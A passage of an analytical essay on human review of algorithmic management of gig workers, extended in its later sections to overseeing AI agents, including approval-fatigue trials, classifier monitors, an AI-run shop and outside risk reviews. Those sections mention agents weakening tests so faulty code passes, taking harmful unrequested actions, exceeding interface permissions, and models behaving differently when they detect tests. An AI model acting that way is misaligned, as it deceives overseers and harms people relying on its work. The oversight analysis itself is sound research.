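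Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaint channel, and almost two-thirds said it consulted workers or their representatives. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, those consultations mainly involved managers. TUAC has reason to stress this point because it wants stricter laws, but if it is right, many firms that reported consulting workers may never have asked the people whose shifts the software sets.

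### What drivers in California reported

Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) reports the most detailed American survey of deactivated drivers. The drivers' group ran the survey with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation, and both campaign on behalf of deactivated drivers. Between April and July 2022, they surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California, using an online questionnaire in four languages that they distributed through their own networks, community groups and Facebook advertisements. They then interviewed 15 of the respondents.

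Two-thirds of the respondents had lost access to an account at some point, temporarily or permanently. This is weak evidence about drivers in general because, as the report warns, drivers who had been deactivated may have been more willing to take part. If only 20% of California's drivers had ever lost access to an account, but they were eight times as likely to respond as other drivers, two-thirds of the respondents would still have reported a deactivation.

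The answers about what happened next are more useful, because they compare deactivated drivers with one another. Thirty percent said the company had given them no reason. The survey also asked about appeals:

| | Deactivated Uber drivers | Deactivated Lyft drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not get enough information on how to appeal | 40% | 16% |
| Appealed and never got a response | 9% | 5% |
| Got a response but felt the company had not seriously considered the appeal | 9% | 7% |
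| Appealed successfully | 10% | 10% |

The Uber and Lyft columns are probably not comparable, so Lyft's better result in the first row may be misleading. Only 39% of the "deactivated Lyft drivers" reported a temporary deactivation by Lyft and 24% a permanent one, so more than a third reported neither. The group therefore seems to include people who drove for Lyft but had been deactivated only by Uber, and who would have had no Lyft deactivation to appeal.

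The Uber column gives a rough estimate of the share of workers who appeal, which the appeal records could not show. If the last three rows do not overlap and cover everyone who appealed, 28% of deactivated Uber drivers appealed, and about 36% of those succeeded. The earlier model of review used an invented appeal rate of 40%. At 28%, review would correct 112 of 1,000 wrongful suspensions, down from 160. Wrongly suspended drivers could well appeal more often than this, since the 28% also reflects drivers whose suspensions were justified or ended within a day or two.

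The 36% success rate in California differs widely from the results in Seattle and New York. In Seattle, 80% of assisted drivers got their accounts back, and in a New York survey reported by Khafagy, 95% of drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out. Most of the difference may come from who answered. The Californian respondents included drivers whose accounts Uber had restored, while the New York survey largely reached people who were still waiting.

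The Californian survey conflicts with the Seattle study on race. Drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates in Seattle, but in the Californian survey 69% of drivers of colour had experienced a deactivation, compared with 57% of white drivers. Language also seems to matter, as 78% of drivers with limited English had experienced a deactivation, compared with 61% of fluent speakers. But the organisers recruited Chinese and Arabic speakers through community groups, which may have been in touch with these drivers because they were in trouble.

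Several drivers said they offered evidence that the companies did not want. One, accused of staring at a passenger and asking her inappropriate questions, said the passenger had been asleep and offered Lyft his dashcam recordings of all five rides that night. Lyft told him there was no need to upload them. James Jordan, who had driven for Uber since 2016, also offered footage. He learned only when he went to small claims court that Uber had deactivated him because of old passenger complaints. If these accounts are accurate, the reviewers turned down new evidence that might have changed the result.

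Uber and Lyft describe their procedures differently than drivers do. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023) says that support agents read all consumer reports and that human reviewers take part in the "vast majority" of decisions about account access. A Lyft representative, quoted by The Root, called the Californian report "flawed to its core" and said that Lyft investigates safety reports from riders and drivers. The companies' and drivers' accounts could both be true, because a driver who receives a standard message cannot tell how long an employee spent on the case, or whether one looked at it at all. Drivers' answers can therefore establish that nobody contacted them, but not whether a human reviewed their case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave weight to this lack of contact when it dismissed Uber's reviews in Kraków as a formality.

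Later reports focus on automated support. *Driven Out By AI*, by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, surveyed 727 American drivers who had lost an account in the previous five years. It describes a broken appeals process and, in its subtitle, a "chatbot hell". Since everyone in the sample had been deactivated, and the group was already campaigning for better appeals, the survey cannot show how common the problem is. The complaint still matters for any law that requires human review only on request. If a chatbot handles the request and does not recognise it as an appeal, the company's reviewers may never see the case, however good they are.

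California has required an appeals process since 2020, when voters passed Proposition 22, which classed app-based drivers as independent contractors. Wallace (2026), in *USA*, reports that Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had ignored this requirement. The group also co-sponsored the survey. Uber's records of appeals received and answered would be far better evidence for either side than a questionnaire.

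### Whether European workers know what to ask about

European surveys have better samples, but they mostly measure exposure and awareness. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues telephoned a random sample of mobile numbers in all 27 EU member states and obtained 70,316 responses. About 2% of workers were subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management that the researchers identified. Another 7%, many of them in transport, logistics and mining, had software that tracked their location and directed their work. Both groups reported more stress and less autonomy than other workers. Office staff whose software assessed their activity and performance did not seem much worse off.

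Workers have to know that software is used to manage them before they can ask how it works. *Algorithmic management*, by the service-sector union federation UNI Europa and the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, reports that 34% of about 1,400 survey respondents did not know whether their employer used such tools. Most respondents worked in telecommunications and information technology, so they were probably better placed than most people to notice. The result also casts doubt on surveys that ask workers how widespread the tools are, because many respondents have to guess.

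Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, produced with the European Labour Authority, covers 3,830 people in 15 countries who do their platform work entirely online, such as translators and programmers. They generally knew how their platform operated but knew much less about their rights at work, particularly on social security. The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all platform workers. The pattern is still plausible, because platforms benefit when freelancers understand how to bid for jobs but gain nothing when they learn how to challenge their rankings.

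In a survey published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, fewer than half of respondents in Finland were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms. None of these European figures shows how many workers asked for an explanation, how many received one, or how many reached a person who could change the result. A future survey could put those questions to everyone who experienced an automated decision in the past year, including those who never complained.

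### What workers get when they ask for their data

A worker who does know her rights can ask the company for her data, but the disputes over Uber's buried request form and its PDF files showed how much can go wrong before she has anything to read. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues' study of Washington's drivers' union cites research in which gig companies typically supplied information in formats that computers cannot easily process, such as images of receipts.

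A complete, well-organised file may still not explain a decision. Suppose that Samira, the invented Florence courier, asks for her location data for the 60 shifts before her suspension. If the app recorded her position every ten seconds during six-hour shifts, she receives 129,600 rows, including those for the long stop beside her broken scooter. But the file does not include the fraud query's rule, which might be to flag any stop of more than 20 minutes within 300 metres of a courier's home. Without the rule, she cannot know which rows matter. The file also leaves out other couriers' data. Her excellence score depended on how she compared with the rest of the fleet, so she could not recalculate it from her own data even if she had the formula.

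Gradual changes are even harder to trace. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, considers a freelancer whose invitations from clients taper off over several months. Demand may have fallen, clients may want something else, the freelancer may have edited her profile, or the platform may have lowered her ranking. The freelancer can't tell which, because the result looks the same to her in each case. Wang proposes that platforms keep records linking each change in a worker's ranking or eligibility to a date, a category of job and the amount of work available at the time. A reviewer could then distinguish a fall in demand from a decision by the platform, which neither the reviewer nor the freelancer could do from a list of past jobs alone.

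Raw data are most useful once the worker knows the accusation, as with the Seattle driver who could prove that he worked only at weekends. Data can also expose mistakes in the company's file. In one Washington case, the company excluded a disputed trip, and the union's attorneys used the trip's coordinates to show that it had taken place in Vancouver, Washington. A tool had copied the driver's records directly, so the attorneys did not have to wait for the company to send them.

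### FareShare and the cost of making a claim

That tool, FareShare, addresses a narrow obstacle, which is calculating the back pay a Washington driver can claim. Union staff used to photograph each weekly earnings statement on the driver's phone. A paralegal or attorney then typed the figures into a spreadsheet and calculated the interest separately. Staff sometimes lost track of which year a statement came from, and if a week was missing, the driver needed another appointment.

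With FareShare, the driver signs in to an Uber or Lyft account through a web page, and an outside data company, Argyle, copies the trip and pay history. An attorney enters the deactivation date, and the software produces a report of the lost wages and interest. The researchers tested it at the union from 31 December 2024 to 31 March 2025, and 122 users connected 178 accounts.

The time needed to collect a driver's earnings data fell from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the time needed to produce the report fell from two or three hours to about two minutes. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues put the possible saving at over 95%. The actual saving was probably smaller, because 35 of the 178 accounts (20%) failed to transfer their data, and staff kept taking screenshots as additional evidence. If the old method took 175 minutes per case, staff still spend 25 minutes on screenshots every time, and one report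 in five has to be done by hand, the new average would be about 59 minutes, which is still a saving of two-thirds.

Drivers and attorneys also had trouble using the tool. Uber's security system sometimes emailed drivers to warn of a sign-in from Chicago while they sat in the union's office near Seattle, and some feared that Uber would lock them out again. Others missed the button that shared their data with the union. The consent form followed university research rules, and drivers with limited English found it intimidating. When transfers repeatedly failed, the attorneys had no technician to call and gave up on the tool for some cases.

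The trial measured staff time and usability, and only two attorneys completed the usability questionnaire. It did not measure whether drivers recovered more money or won more often. Drivers could plausibly recover more, because the union's totals come to only about $2,500 for each reactivated driver, and a quick, well-documented claim is harder to bargain away. FareShare cannot show why the company closed the account, so it helps less in arguing whether the deactivation was fair.

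Legislators could have removed much of this work by requiring companies to hand over the earnings figures, a possibility the researchers raise. Seattle's earlier ordinance came close to requiring this, because its default of $200 a day made missing earnings records expensive for the company.

### Representatives who can see the whole system

An individual request reveals one worker's data, but a union or works council can ask about the rule that applies to everyone. In 2021 Spain required employers in all sectors to tell workers' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or continued employment. The EU's platform work directive also requires platforms to consult representatives. With this information, a representative in Samira's city could object to the weight the score gives to ratings that couriers cannot trace to a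 delivery.

The Spanish law gives representatives information but no veto, and a firm without elected representatives has nobody to inform. Making sense of the information also takes money, and unions told Euronews (2025) that they could not afford to hire experts on algorithms. Euronews also reports that UNI Europa counted 23 agreements across Europe that mention algorithmic management, some negotiated by Spain's two largest union confederations. Such agreements may change a great deal or almost nothing, so the count shows that unions are bargaining over algorithms but not whether schedules or dismissals became fairer.

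German works councils have more power. An employer needs the council's consent before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council needs an expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess an AI system. The council oversees the system as a whole and can stop it, which an employee who reviews individual suspensions can almost never do.

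Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* tested what such consultation could achieve. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the design and agreed on versions that they judged kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

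The experiment shows that such agreements are possible, at least in firms where the two sides are used to negotiating. However, it took place in a laboratory, where nobody had to use the system for a year or meet a delivery deadline with it, and the people who evaluated the design had just agreed on it. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries. Surveys from the Nordic countries provide similar evidence. TUAC notes that the harm to workers was smaller where they had substantial influence over company decisions. But firms that listen to their staff may also treat them better in other ways, so this influence may not explain the whole difference.

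### Limits on the rule itself: warehouse quotas

Several American states have gone further and restricted what employers may demand through the software. Warehouses are an obvious place for such limits because the system counts almost everything. Cheon and Erickson studied Amazon's warehouses for two years, following workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. They found that the system's records did not always match the work people had done, and that a human had to sort out the difference. Sixteen interviews can establish that these mismatches happen and how they arise, but not how many shifts they affect.

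California's law, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota and of the penalty for missing it. Employers may not discipline anyone for missing a quota they have not disclosed, or one that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or the toilet. A worker who believes a quota has broken these rules can request 90 days of her own speed data, which the employer must supply within 21 days. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

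In June 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses, because it had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas because it assessed people over time and in relation to their colleagues. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly such a system. If the standard depends on how fast everyone else works, the employer has no fixed number to disclose, and a worker who speeds up to be safe makes the standard harder for others to meet. Glovo's rescaled scores raise the same difficulty.

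The fine concerned disclosure, so it doesn't show whether anyone now works more slowly or gets hurt less. Researchers could study injuries, because many American warehouses have to report them to the federal government each year. They could compare the change in injury rates at Californian warehouses after 2022 with the change in states without a quota law. The comparison would be imperfect, partly because the pandemic disrupted the earlier years. A company such as Amazon may also change its software everywhere at once, in which case the law could have worked without the comparison showing any difference between the states.

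In principle, changing a rule can prevent far more errors than reviewing its results can correct. Suppose a warehouse's software issues 200 unjustified warnings a month because it counts toilet breaks as idle time. If review corrects 16% of them, the share in the original model, 32 warnings are withdrawn and 168 remain. If the employer stops counting the breaks, all 200 warnings disappear, including those of workers who would never have complained. Foodinho's suspension of its faulty selfie checks worked the same way, though nobody has published how many blocks it prevented.

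But somebody has to discover the fault first. If a worn-out scanner causes another 100 warnings and nobody notices, a law about toilet breaks doesn't help those workers. The first sign may be a worker telling a reviewer that she scanned every item and the system missed a dozen. Her complaint helps everyone who used the scanner if the reviewer can have it tested and reopen the other 99 cases, instead of only withdrawing her warning.

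## What carries over to the oversight of more capable AI, and what does not

The software in the cases so far scored couriers, flagged drivers and closed accounts. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, can do far more of a manager's job, and one in San Francisco runs a shop with human staff. The record of human review on ride-hailing and delivery apps is relevant to such systems only where the reasons review failed or succeeded also apply to them, and only some of those reasons do.

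### A shop manager that needed reminding of its own rules

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, wanted to see whether one could run a business without human input. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its first test, a vending machine at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For a more ambitious test, a shop called Andon Market, the lab signed a three-year lease, gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, in some cases after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes.

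In August 2026 the lab reported that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but had stopped applying it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the staff handbook prescribed a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

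Years before the Luna case, Uber's software permanently removed low-rated drivers with no human involved, according to the Dutch data protection authority. Uber denies this. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* describes the Luna case as the first time an AI fired a human, and *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents it as an early glimpse of an AI boss. Luna's employee had more protection than the Uber drivers, because people started the assessment, reviewed the result and acted on it, and Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the pay. The agent's wider role is new. It hired the employee, wrote the rule, gave the warnings and kept the attendance record.

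Much of Luna's other work apparently had no human check. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that nobody approved first. A reader had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's, but the post gives only a few examples from one week. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted figures from Uber rather than a description of its procedure. If the post is accurate, though, humans at the shop review dismissals but not schedules, which affect staff every week.

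### How much work people still supervise

AI developers use agents on a far larger scale than one shop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

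Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake, because Anthropic counts who led a piece of work and Google counts whether a human took any part in a code change. Someone who typed one sentence of instructions and someone who rewrote half the code may both have "steered" it. Article 22 of the GDPR also fails to distinguish between such different levels of human involvement.

The time available for supervision is shrinking relative to the work. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. In interactive sessions, the agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer.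 This idle time gives an employer a reason to reduce the number of questions agents ask, just as a platform has a reason to keep each review short.

### Whether a nominal reviewer is any use

On the delivery apps, an employee with 30 seconds per case could satisfy a law that required only human involvement. Someone overseeing AI agents could satisfy such a law in the same way, and in this case there are measurements of what a reviewer with so little time catches.

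Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August.

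A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, just as a high reversal rate does not prove that a platform's decisions are bad. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. To measure how well people check, someone has to plant a command they should refuse. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* describes how Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Midway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead.

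The published totals make it possible to work out every combination:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. All 1,053 testers could have refused with one click. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires system designers to provide this kind of ability. A rule requiring only a person's approval would have been satisfied in every session, including the 910 in which the tester approved the dangerous command.

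The testers got worse over long sessions, stopping about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after more than 50 requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If the decline were similar for suspensions, an employee who spent 30 seconds reviewing each one would show the same drop after 25 minutes.

The earlier model of sign-off assumed that a checker would stop 16% of wrongful suspensions before they took effect. The testers' 13.6% is close to that invented figure, but there are reasons not to apply it directly to suspensions. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. On the other hand, the commands they saw were obviously dangerous, whereas a wrongful suspension can look ordinary in the company's file. The testing method transfers better than the figure, because a platform could mix invented cases with known answers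 into its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, without affecting a real courier's account.

### When people do disagree with an agent

Vonk reports that the same users who refused 3% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were not approving everything automatically. A plan states what the agent is about to do in terms the user cares about, and the user can usually compare it with what they wanted. A request to run one command gives them little to compare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found a matching division of labour, in which people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

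That seems to favour having people review the plan, while they are still paying attention. But users may reject a plan only because it is for the wrong feature, so the 39% does not show that they can tell a safe plan from a dangerous one. There is also evidence that experts defer to agents on important choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which of two options the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been around 50%.

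The analysts did not necessarily make mistakes, because such choices often have more than one reasonable answer. In the University of Washington résumé experiment, participants also followed the advice when the candidates were equally good. People tend to adopt a recommendation when they have no view of their own, and can resist it if they have already decided what they want. This would explain both the 39% and the 86%, and it fits the older finding that people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. An analyst could, for example, write down how to treat missing data before opening the agent's draft. If so, a law on human oversight should give as much attention to the order in which reviewers see things as to their title.

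### Checklists, and files that the agent wrote

Uber's reviewers could consider only five matters, so they had to disregard what Umair Ayyub, the Canberra courier, wrote about parking and traffic. The problem was the list, and an AI checker following the same instructions would have had to disregard his comments too. A classifier works from criteria that someone has set, and in the trial it let through 116 commands that the researchers regarded as plainly dangerous. The testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. The commands the classifier missed were mostly harder for people to catch too.

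Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first, but a second person who sees the same screen and answers the same question will often fail on the same ones. This overlap is a stronger reason than fatigue to give a human reviewer different information, such as the courier's account by telephone.

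An AI agent can write the file that a reviewer uses to check its recommendation, so the reviewer may miss errors in that file. On a delivery app, software records the courier's position and the company's staff read the record. Luna both kept the attendance record and recommended the dismissal. Its record showed six late arrivals when there had been 17, an error that happened to favour the employee. If an agent instead recorded late arrivals that had not happened, the file would look just as tidy, and a conscientious reviewer who relied on it would confirm an unjust dismissal. The reviewer needs a source that the agent did not write, such as a door log or the employee's own account.

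The standard of review can be narrow. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that the lab would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that this dismissal was neither because the policy had been clearly stated. A legal dismissal can still be a poor decision, for instance if a different shift would have solved the problem that made the employee late. The Next Web's account gives the number of late arrivals but no explanation from the employee. Washington State's just-cause standard requires more than that a dismissal be legal, and reviewers could apply the same standard to an agent's recommendations.

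### Who objects when an agent makes a mistake

Most drivers whom Seattle's resolution centre helped got their accounts back. This is partly because a driver who has lost an income knows that something has happened, has facts the company lacks, and will spend weeks pursuing the matter. Another reason is that drivers who take the trouble to appeal are more likely than the average suspended driver to have a good case.

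An agent's requests for permission don't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. An engineer quoted by Fortin likened supervising agents to minding children who cry as loudly over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends ten seconds on each, they work for nearly three hours for each dangerous request, and then probably miss it. By comparison, if half of all appeals are justified and each takes 20 minutes, a reviewer comes across a real error every 40 minutes on average, and has someone's statement pointing to it.

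Many people whom agents harm will never send such a statement. The Next Web mentions an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list in Australia because the booking system's interface allowed it. A person who drops off a list may assume the gym is busy. Applicants whom Luna turned down are in a similar position, and some may not have known that an AI was choosing, because Luna did not always disclose this unless asked. Errors in a worker's favour also go unreported. The employee had no reason to complain about the 11 late arrivals Luna ignored, and a customer who found the shop still closed 68 minutes after opening time could not have known that an agent was failing to apply a rule.

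Errors inside software can be even harder to trace to anyone. If an agent weakens a test so that faulty code passes, the first person to suffer may be a user of a different product a year later. In the earlier model, review corrects nothing if nobody appeals, however good the reviewer is. The right to contest a decision is therefore a valuable protection for workers but a poor basis for overseeing agents in general. Where nobody will complain, a company has to look for errors, by examining a random sample of the agent's actions or paying someone to find fault with them.

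### Independence, and the power to reverse

In both Amsterdam and Australia, an appeal body rejected a review process that the first decision-maker had accepted. Similarly, an outside reviewer has now questioned part of an AI developer's assessment of its own models. Anthropic showed METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

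The disagreement shows that someone outside the company, with access to the evidence, can reach a different view on whether an alarm should have sounded, though it does not show that METR was right. A company has an interest in answering that question one way, so the mechanism seems to carry over. But METR's powers are weaker than those of Washington's panel, which can order a company to restore an account and pay the driver. METR can publish an opinion, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from it, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. That would give them better evidence than most tribunals see, but the plan as described does not mention any power to stop a model.

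The power to reverse an agent's action also depends on what the action was. A platform can reopen an account and pay for lost time, but some of what an agent does cannot be undone. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic rates harmful actions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is overwriting a temporary file, 7 is deleting records from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A right of appeal has some value at the lower end of the scale and almost none at the top, where only a check before the action helps.

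### Delay

Drivers who lost their income in 2018 waited eight years for the Dutch authority to fine Uber. When people oversee AI agents, a delay of hours can be too long. At the ratio that Anthropic measured, an employee who checks only at the end of an eight-hour day has 48 hours of agents' work to examine, and some of it may rest on a mistake made that morning. METR's review was quick by the standards of data protection law, but it came out 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If the early-warning threshold had been crossed in July, the warning would not have come until November.

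Delay during an investigation is less of a problem with AI agents than with workers. A suspended courier loses money from the first day, so a platform that suspends first and investigates afterwards harms innocent people. Workers should therefore keep their access until someone has heard their side. That reason doesn't apply to agents, which don't need an income. A company can stop an agent on a slight suspicion and take a week to find out what happened, which delays its work by a week. Stopping an agent is harder once other things depend on it, for example when it sets a shop's weekly rota and nobody else there can take payments. When two visitors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June, Luna was offline and the human employee had no authority to accept money.

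### What the platforms' failures do not show

Much of the poor oversight at the delivery apps resulted from company decisions about instructions and money, so it doesn't show that people cannot oversee software. Uber told its reviewers to ignore most of what a courier might say. Foodinho could have reviewed each block and deactivation thoroughly if it had paid for the extra staff. The companies benefited from these decisions, at least until a court or regulator intervened. A better-instructed reviewer with 20 minutes and a telephone could have reviewed these cases properly.

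The testers in Anthropic's trial failed for a different reason. They were free to refuse a dangerous command but still approved it, probably out of habit or automation bias. Back pay and fines can change what a platform instructs its staff to do, but they can't keep a tired developer attentive through dozens of permission requests, so a law that worked well against Uber's checklist could do little here. Companies' interests still matter with AI agents, since an employer that rewards output gives its staff a reason to approve quickly.

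The competence a reviewer needs also differs. A person of ordinary intelligence can settle whether Samira's scooter broke down by looking at the mechanic's receipt. Checking an agent's research may require as much knowledge as doing it, and more time than anyone has. If an agent writes 3,000 lines of code in an hour and a careful engineer can read 300 in that time, each hour of the agent's work needs ten hours of reading. Experts have this problem too. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better, so the people best able to spot a mistake were also delegating the most work at a time.

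Anthropic has described a scenario, reported by The Decoder, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. In that scenario, rare cases of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, compound by "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Nothing on a delivery app resembles this, because Glovo's score could not rewrite itself and the company could have corrected the formula at any time. Models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so good results from planted errors and audits may not hold in ordinary work.

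### Better reviewers, firmer limits or more AI

People draw quite different conclusions from the same evidence. Those who want to strengthen human review, such as the Australian transport union, which called for human-led processes at Uber, can say that it has not yet had a fair trial, because the platforms gave their reviewers too little time and information, and Anthropic's testers had only a line of text and a button. When users saw a plan they could understand, they rejected it 39% of the time. Vonk had chosen auto mode before Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in August. He would still configure it himself, and points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

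The case for strengthened review depends on how many decisions there are. Andon Market dismissed one employee in its first months. A person could spend a full day reviewing that decision, telephoning the employee and comparing the attendance record with the door camera, and the extra work would be trivial. Nobody can do the same for every command an agent runs. Strengthened review therefore makes sense for rare decisions with serious effects on someone, and the European Union's platform work directive, which requires a human decision for suspensions and dismissals, covers roughly the right ones. The case for strengthened review as a general rule for agents is much less convincing.

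Others would give up case-by-case approval and rely on limits, audits and liability. Green, who criticized oversight policies before most of these agents existed, wanted institutions to justify the whole arrangement in advance. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software company, argues that real oversight is "a boundary somebody decided in advance", which the system enforces and records. An agent without permission to delete live records cannot delete them, however inattentive its user is. The American limits on warehouse quotas follow the same logic.

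But someone has to set and maintain the boundary. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. Users who can set their own limits often set very loose ones. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and 48% of those users had allowed either any command or whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive. Audits are difficult too, as New York City's weak checks on hiring tools showed.

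Liability works only if somebody notices the harm and there is a company to sue. Both conditions hold for Luna's employee, since Andon Labs is the employer and reviewed the dismissal. The person who dropped off the gym's waiting list would first have to find out that an agent was responsible. Liability is therefore most useful in the same cases as the right to contest a decision, and like that right, it does little for people who don't know that an agent harmed them.

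The remaining group expects AI to check AI better than people can, and it has the most striking numbers. In addition to the trial, Anthropic had a model rate sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not clearly asked for, at severity 7 or above, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two sets of users may have been doing different work. The advantage was also smaller than in the trial, where people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. In the real sessions, the rate of harmful actions was about 2.6 times as high with human approval as in auto mode. This may be because developers are more careful with their own systems than paid testers were, or because real harm is less obvious than a planted command.

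It is hard to accept the argument in *Unless* that the trial is especially credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish an embarrassing figure about its product. The figure made the old approval system look bad just as the company was promoting its replacement, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* advertises longer autonomous work as one of the benefits. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a bias in the design to explain easily, but an independent group should repeat the trial with commands it chooses itself.

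Even if the experiment were repeated successfully, it would cover only errors that everyone recognises as errors. The researchers could score the classifier because they had planted the dangerous commands and knew the right answer. To measure whether an AI checker judges dismissals better than a person does, somebody would first have to decide, in a few hundred real cases, which workers should have kept their jobs, and they could not do that from the company's file alone.
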